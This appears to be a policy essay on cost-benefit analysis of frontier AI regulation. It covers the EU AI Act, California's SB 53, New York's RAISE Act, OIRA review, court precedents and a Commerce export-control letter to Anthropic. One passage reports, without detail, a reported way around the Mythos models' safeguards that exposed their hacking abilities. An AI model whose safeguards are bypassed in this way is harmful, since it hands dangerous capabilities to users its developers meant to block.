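The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act compared five versions of the law, from voluntary labels to binding rules for every AI system, and recommended binding rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Commission estimated that making an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, comply with the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that checking its compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It estimated a total cost for Europe of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. It mostly described the gains in safety and rights without giving them a money value.

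The comparison helped the Commission argue against regulating all AI systems, so the analysis probably did affect that choice. But the assessment predates ChatGPT. The duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act closest to a frontier AI rule, entered the text during later negotiations. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, published a new assessment of these duties, so there is no official estimate for them.

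American states have passed frontier AI laws with even less analysis. Legislative staff usually estimate what a bill would cost the state itself, such as the salaries of new officials, but they don't normally estimate what it would cost companies or how much harm it would prevent. SB 53 passed with only this kind of estimate. SB 813 raised harder economic questions because it would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. Certification might make developers more careful and protection from lawsuits might make them less so, but a fiscal estimate doesn't cover either effect.

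SB 53's supporters expected the law to produce the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in bad policies and acting late may leave people exposed. Under the law, companies publish their safety practices and report incidents, and officials use what they learn to write better rules. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their published frameworks must be, and how to sort the incident reports. The law's cost and usefulness will depend on those choices.

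New York's RAISE Act follows California's SB 53 closely. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists the main differences. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register their ownership and pay a share of the state's costs. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since the same companies already have to obey California's law, an analyst would count only these additions as New York's costs, and only what the additional reports achieve as its benefits.

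New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and Illinois's law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). By early December 2026, neither New York nor California appeared to have published an economic impact statement under its law. The steps New York's governor had announced by September were practical, such as a new oversight office and its first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

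State agencies have to analyze the rules they write. A New York agency must publish a regulatory impact statement with most proposed rules, and a California agency must prepare a detailed economic assessment for any regulation with effects above $50 million a year. New York's financial regulator can write rules under the RAISE Act, and would normally have to publish such a statement if it proposed any. But the main duties are in the statute, so companies must register and report whether or not the regulator writes any rules.

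A cost estimate may have influenced California's rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, which concern ordinary business software more than frontier AI. The state's privacy agency estimated that its draft rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. Governor Newsom and business groups objected, and the agency narrowed the rules in 2025. The objectors could quote the estimate, but they might have succeeded without it.

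### Ways around the federal test

Congress can avoid the federal test most easily, because Executive Order 12866 binds agencies, not legislators. The Congressional Budget Office tells members when a bill would impose more than about $200 million a year in costs on private companies, but it doesn't weigh those costs against the benefits. If Congress put detailed duties in a statute, as New York did, developers would have to follow them without any agency rule, but an agency would have to analyze any details that Congress left to it.

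State laws are also not subject to the test, but the federal government may try to override them. In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) considers the New York and California laws likely targets. If the challenges succeeded, any replacement written by a federal agency would have to pass OIRA review and fit within the regulatory budget, neither of which applied to the state laws.

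A voluntary framework needs no cost-benefit analysis because it creates no legal duty. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up a framework under which developers can work with the government before releasing frontier models. Later that month, OpenAI released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Users lose as much from a requested delay as from an ordered one, and a company may find such a request hard to refuse when the government has just restricted a competitor.

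That competitor was Anthropic. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it a letter that required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the letter to a US company that had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities.

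Two weeks later Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the June 12 order as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. Lutnick then withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and the models returned on July 1.

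Nobody had to estimate the costs or benefits of the restriction Commerce imposed by letter on one company, because Executive Order 12866 covers only statements "of general applicability". The order also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, but that exemption doesn't extend to rules on exporting civilian goods, which is why OIRA's July 2026 list included four export-control rules. If Commerce had published the same restriction as a rule for every model with similar abilities, OIRA would normally have reviewed it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

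The costs could easily have been large enough for a full analysis. If the two models were worth only $2 billion a year more to users than the older models they fell back on, losing them for 19 days would have cost users about $104 million, over the $100 million threshold.

Defenders of the letter could reply that an agency facing an urgent threat can't wait up to 90 days for OIRA, and that a few weeks without two models is a small loss if the danger was serious. They may be right, but outsiders can't check. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent private letters of this kind to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment. Those letters usually concerned sales to particular customers, and a ban covering every foreign national worldwide had no precedent.

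The legal basis is also new. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely isn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority. The customer couldn't simply argue that Commerce had failed to weigh the costs, because the export control statute exempts such decisions from the ordinary law on how courts review agencies.

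### How often analysis stops a rule

An analysis can stop a rule inside an agency only if officials see it before they decide. Often they don't, and some agencies write the analysis after the rule. An earlier survey of the evidence by the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock, quoted in a 2012 paper by Jerry Ellig and colleagues, found that analysis rarely dictates an agency's decision and more often affects its details. An analysis without numbers seldom gives officials a reason to change their plans, and Caroline Cecot and Hahn found that only 37 of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 had numbers for at least some costs and some benefits.

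OIRA can then return a draft or press the agency to withdraw it. Agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during OIRA review, and OIRA formally returned less than 1%, according to figures Dudley published in 2022. The 6% includes rules that agencies dropped for political reasons or resubmitted later, so it overstates how often a weak analysis stopped a rule. But it leaves out rules that agencies never sent because they expected OIRA to object, and nobody knows how many there are.

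A lot depends on who runs OIRA. John Graham, its administrator under President George W. Bush, returned 14 rules in 2001 with public letters explaining what was wrong. Returns fell to four in 2002 and then to two or fewer a year for the rest of that administration.

The public policy scholar Stuart Shapiro concluded in 2019 that politics usually prevails when it conflicts with analysis. Bridget Dooling, who used to work at OIRA, writes that its staff call this "getting rolled". The office has only about 50 people, and a president who badly wants a rule can generally get it.

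Presidents who want to repeal rules can do the same. According to *Trump's New "10-Out, 1-In" Executive Order*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favors stronger regulation, many of the first Trump administration's actions went through OIRA in a few days. One analysis from that period predicted that weaker fuel standards would make cars cheaper, and that cheaper cars would mean fewer cars on the road.

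Cost-benefit analysis has sometimes made a rule stricter. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency cut the lead allowed in gasoline by about 90% after its economists showed that the health benefits would far exceed the costs. They could show this because blood tests had found that children's lead levels fell as the lead in gasoline did. Regulators of frontier AI have no comparable measurements yet.

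In mid-2024 it was reasonable to expect that cost-benefit analysis would rarely stop a frontier AI rule. President Biden wanted such rules, OIRA tended to defer to presidents, and courts seldom examined the numbers. Since then the presidency has changed hands, and the White House has restored the 2003 circular, extended OIRA review to most independent agencies and added the ten-for-one rule. A frontier AI rule is therefore more likely to fail today, but mainly because the White House opposes it or because of its cost, regardless of its benefits.

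The ten-for-one rule may have less effect in practice than its wording suggests. When the Government Accountability Office looked at five agencies under the two-for-one rule of President Trump's first term, three said they hadn't needed to postpone any planned rules. Eight of the nine repeals it examined would probably have happened anyway. But the Coast Guard set aside 13 projects that would otherwise have gone ahead, and ten-for-one is a much stricter standard.

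### What courts ask of an analysis

Executive Order 12866 gives nobody the right to sue over a bad analysis. Challengers instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to strike down agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the agency must consider the important aspects of the problem and give reasons that fit its evidence. The test also applies to repeals. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because officials hadn't explained why they dropped the airbag option.

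Companies challenge almost every major rule, and a typical administration wins about 70% of these cases. The first Trump administration had won only about 10% by July 2019, according to Richard Revesz, who later ran OIRA, and the law professor Michael Livermore. Most challenges are about procedure or the agency's legal powers, and few are about its estimates of costs and benefits.

The treatment of costs and benefits decided *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The Securities and Exchange Commission had required companies to include candidates for director nominated by large, long-term shareholders on the ballots sent to all shareholders. The law required the commission to consider effects on efficiency, competition and investment. A federal appeals court in Washington threw the rule out because the commission had framed its costs and benefits "inconsistently and opportunistically". For instance,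 the commission hadn't estimated what companies would spend opposing the nominees, although evidence from earlier contests was available.

Two years later the same court upheld a rule that required some investment funds to register with another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and report data. The funds objected that the regulator had not quantified the benefit of preventing a financial crisis. The court replied that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". This is probably the most helpful precedent for an AI reporting rule, which would also collect data in the hope of preventing a rare disaster. Sunstein argued in a 2018 book that even a rule against financial crises costing $600 million should be upheld on this reasoning, though he would advise the agency to add a break-even analysis.

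The two cases are consistent because the first regulator skipped costs it could have estimated, while the second explained why it couldn't estimate a benefit. An AI agency would be safest if it counted developers' staff, computing and delay costs carefully, and said plainly which parts of the risk it couldn't measure and why.

Congress told the EPA to regulate mercury from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the agency made that finding without considering costs. It later estimated the costs at $9.6 billion a year, against $4 million to $6 million in direct benefits from less mercury and tens of billions of dollars in benefits from removing other pollutants with the same equipment. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that "appropriate" requires some attention to cost, though not a formal cost-benefit analysis. By then, many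 plants had already installed the equipment. If Congress used a similar word in an AI statute, the agency would have to consider costs before it decided to regulate.

Under a 1984 decision involving the oil company Chevron, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this deference and told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. This matters for AI because agencies have been stretching old laws to cover it. The Commerce Department based its 2024 reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A court today would ask whether that act allows permanent reporting by AI developers, and a perfect regulatory impact analysis wouldn't help the agency answer.

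Since 2024, the Supreme Court's rulings have been mixed on how far judges should defer to agencies' factual judgments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court suspended an air pollution rule because the agency hadn't properly answered one objection. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it told judges to defer to an agency's choices about what to study in an environmental review. *Corner Post* (2024) lets companies sue over an old rule within six years of when it first harms them, so a start-up founded in 2035 could challenge an AI rule from 2027.

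Courts have also accepted an agency's decision to treat an uncertain danger as zero. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would never leak once sealed underground. The commission admitted that it wasn't certain, but said that cautious assumptions elsewhere in its analysis made up for this one. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted the assumption and said a court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

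An agency could use this decision equally well to defend a catastrophe estimate of zero, if it wanted to leave AI alone, or an estimate of 1 in 10,000, if it wanted to regulate and explained its reasoning. The main obstacle to regulating is the benzene case of 1980, in which the Court struck down a limit on a workplace chemical because officials hadn't first shown a "significant" risk. The leading opinion suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could count as significant and that one in a billion could not. That ruling interpreted a workplace safety law, so its effect on AI rules would depend on the words Congress chose.

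### Using analysis before an agency acts

These checks all apply to an agency that wants to act. An agency that ignores a danger writes no analysis, sends nothing to OIRA and almost never loses in court. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) argues that this is the main reason cost-benefit analysis has done so little about catastrophes. In his view, better discount rates and better treatment of extreme outcomes would change little unless someone has to calculate the cost of doing nothing.

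He gives several reasons to expect neglect. No agency has clear responsibility for advanced AI the way the EPA does for pollution. Most of the people a global disaster would harm live abroad or haven't been born, so they can't vote in American elections. And voters and officials tend to avoid thinking about dangers that are frightening and hard to control.

Livermore proposes that the President order a government-wide review, led by OIRA with an interagency group. Officials would list catastrophic risks, invite public comments, and look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. These could include new rules, research funding or requests to Congress for new powers. After working through the backlog, the government would repeat the review regularly.

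The idea has precedents. Under Graham, OIRA sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" urging agencies to act, and one helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under President Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that neither effort was an overwhelming success and that both may have drawn staff away from more valuable work.

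His proposal would give more work to OIRA, which already has too much to do, so he wants Congress to pay for more staff. Extra staff wouldn't settle which probabilities to use, and specialists have differed by a factor of 100 on some catastrophic risks. The review could still recommend cheap measures that pass a cost-benefit test even on the lowest probability estimates, such as a reporting rule that costs $10 million a year.

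Sceptics might also worry that a team hired to find catastrophes will find too many. Livermore concedes that people sometimes overestimate vivid and dreaded dangers, and he relies on the net-benefits test to filter out weak proposals. That test would work badly for risks whose size nobody can measure. A president who opposed AI rules could cancel the review or staff it with people who agreed.

Phillips-Robins would give more of the work to the agencies. Each would keep a register of the catastrophic risks in its field and send OIRA a yearly plan with experts' estimates of their probability and size. The plans would also propose rules or legislation, and agencies could no longer ignore a risk merely because its probability fell below some cutoff. He hopes the published plans would attract attention from Congress and the press. But he reports that agencies treat their existing planning duties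 as a routine exercise, and they could easily treat this one the same way.

Neither proposal would have applied to the letter to Anthropic. Just Security wants Commerce to explain publicly what threat it saw, what would remove it, and whether other companies' models have the same problem. Congress could go further and require a short account of costs and benefits within, say, 60 days of any such letter. Officials would object that describing the weakness might teach attackers how to use it. They could give the description of the weakness to Congress in secret and still publish how many users lost access and for how long. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control specifying which technical features of a model cause concern. Other developers would then know whether their models were covered, and OIRA would normally review the control before it took effect.
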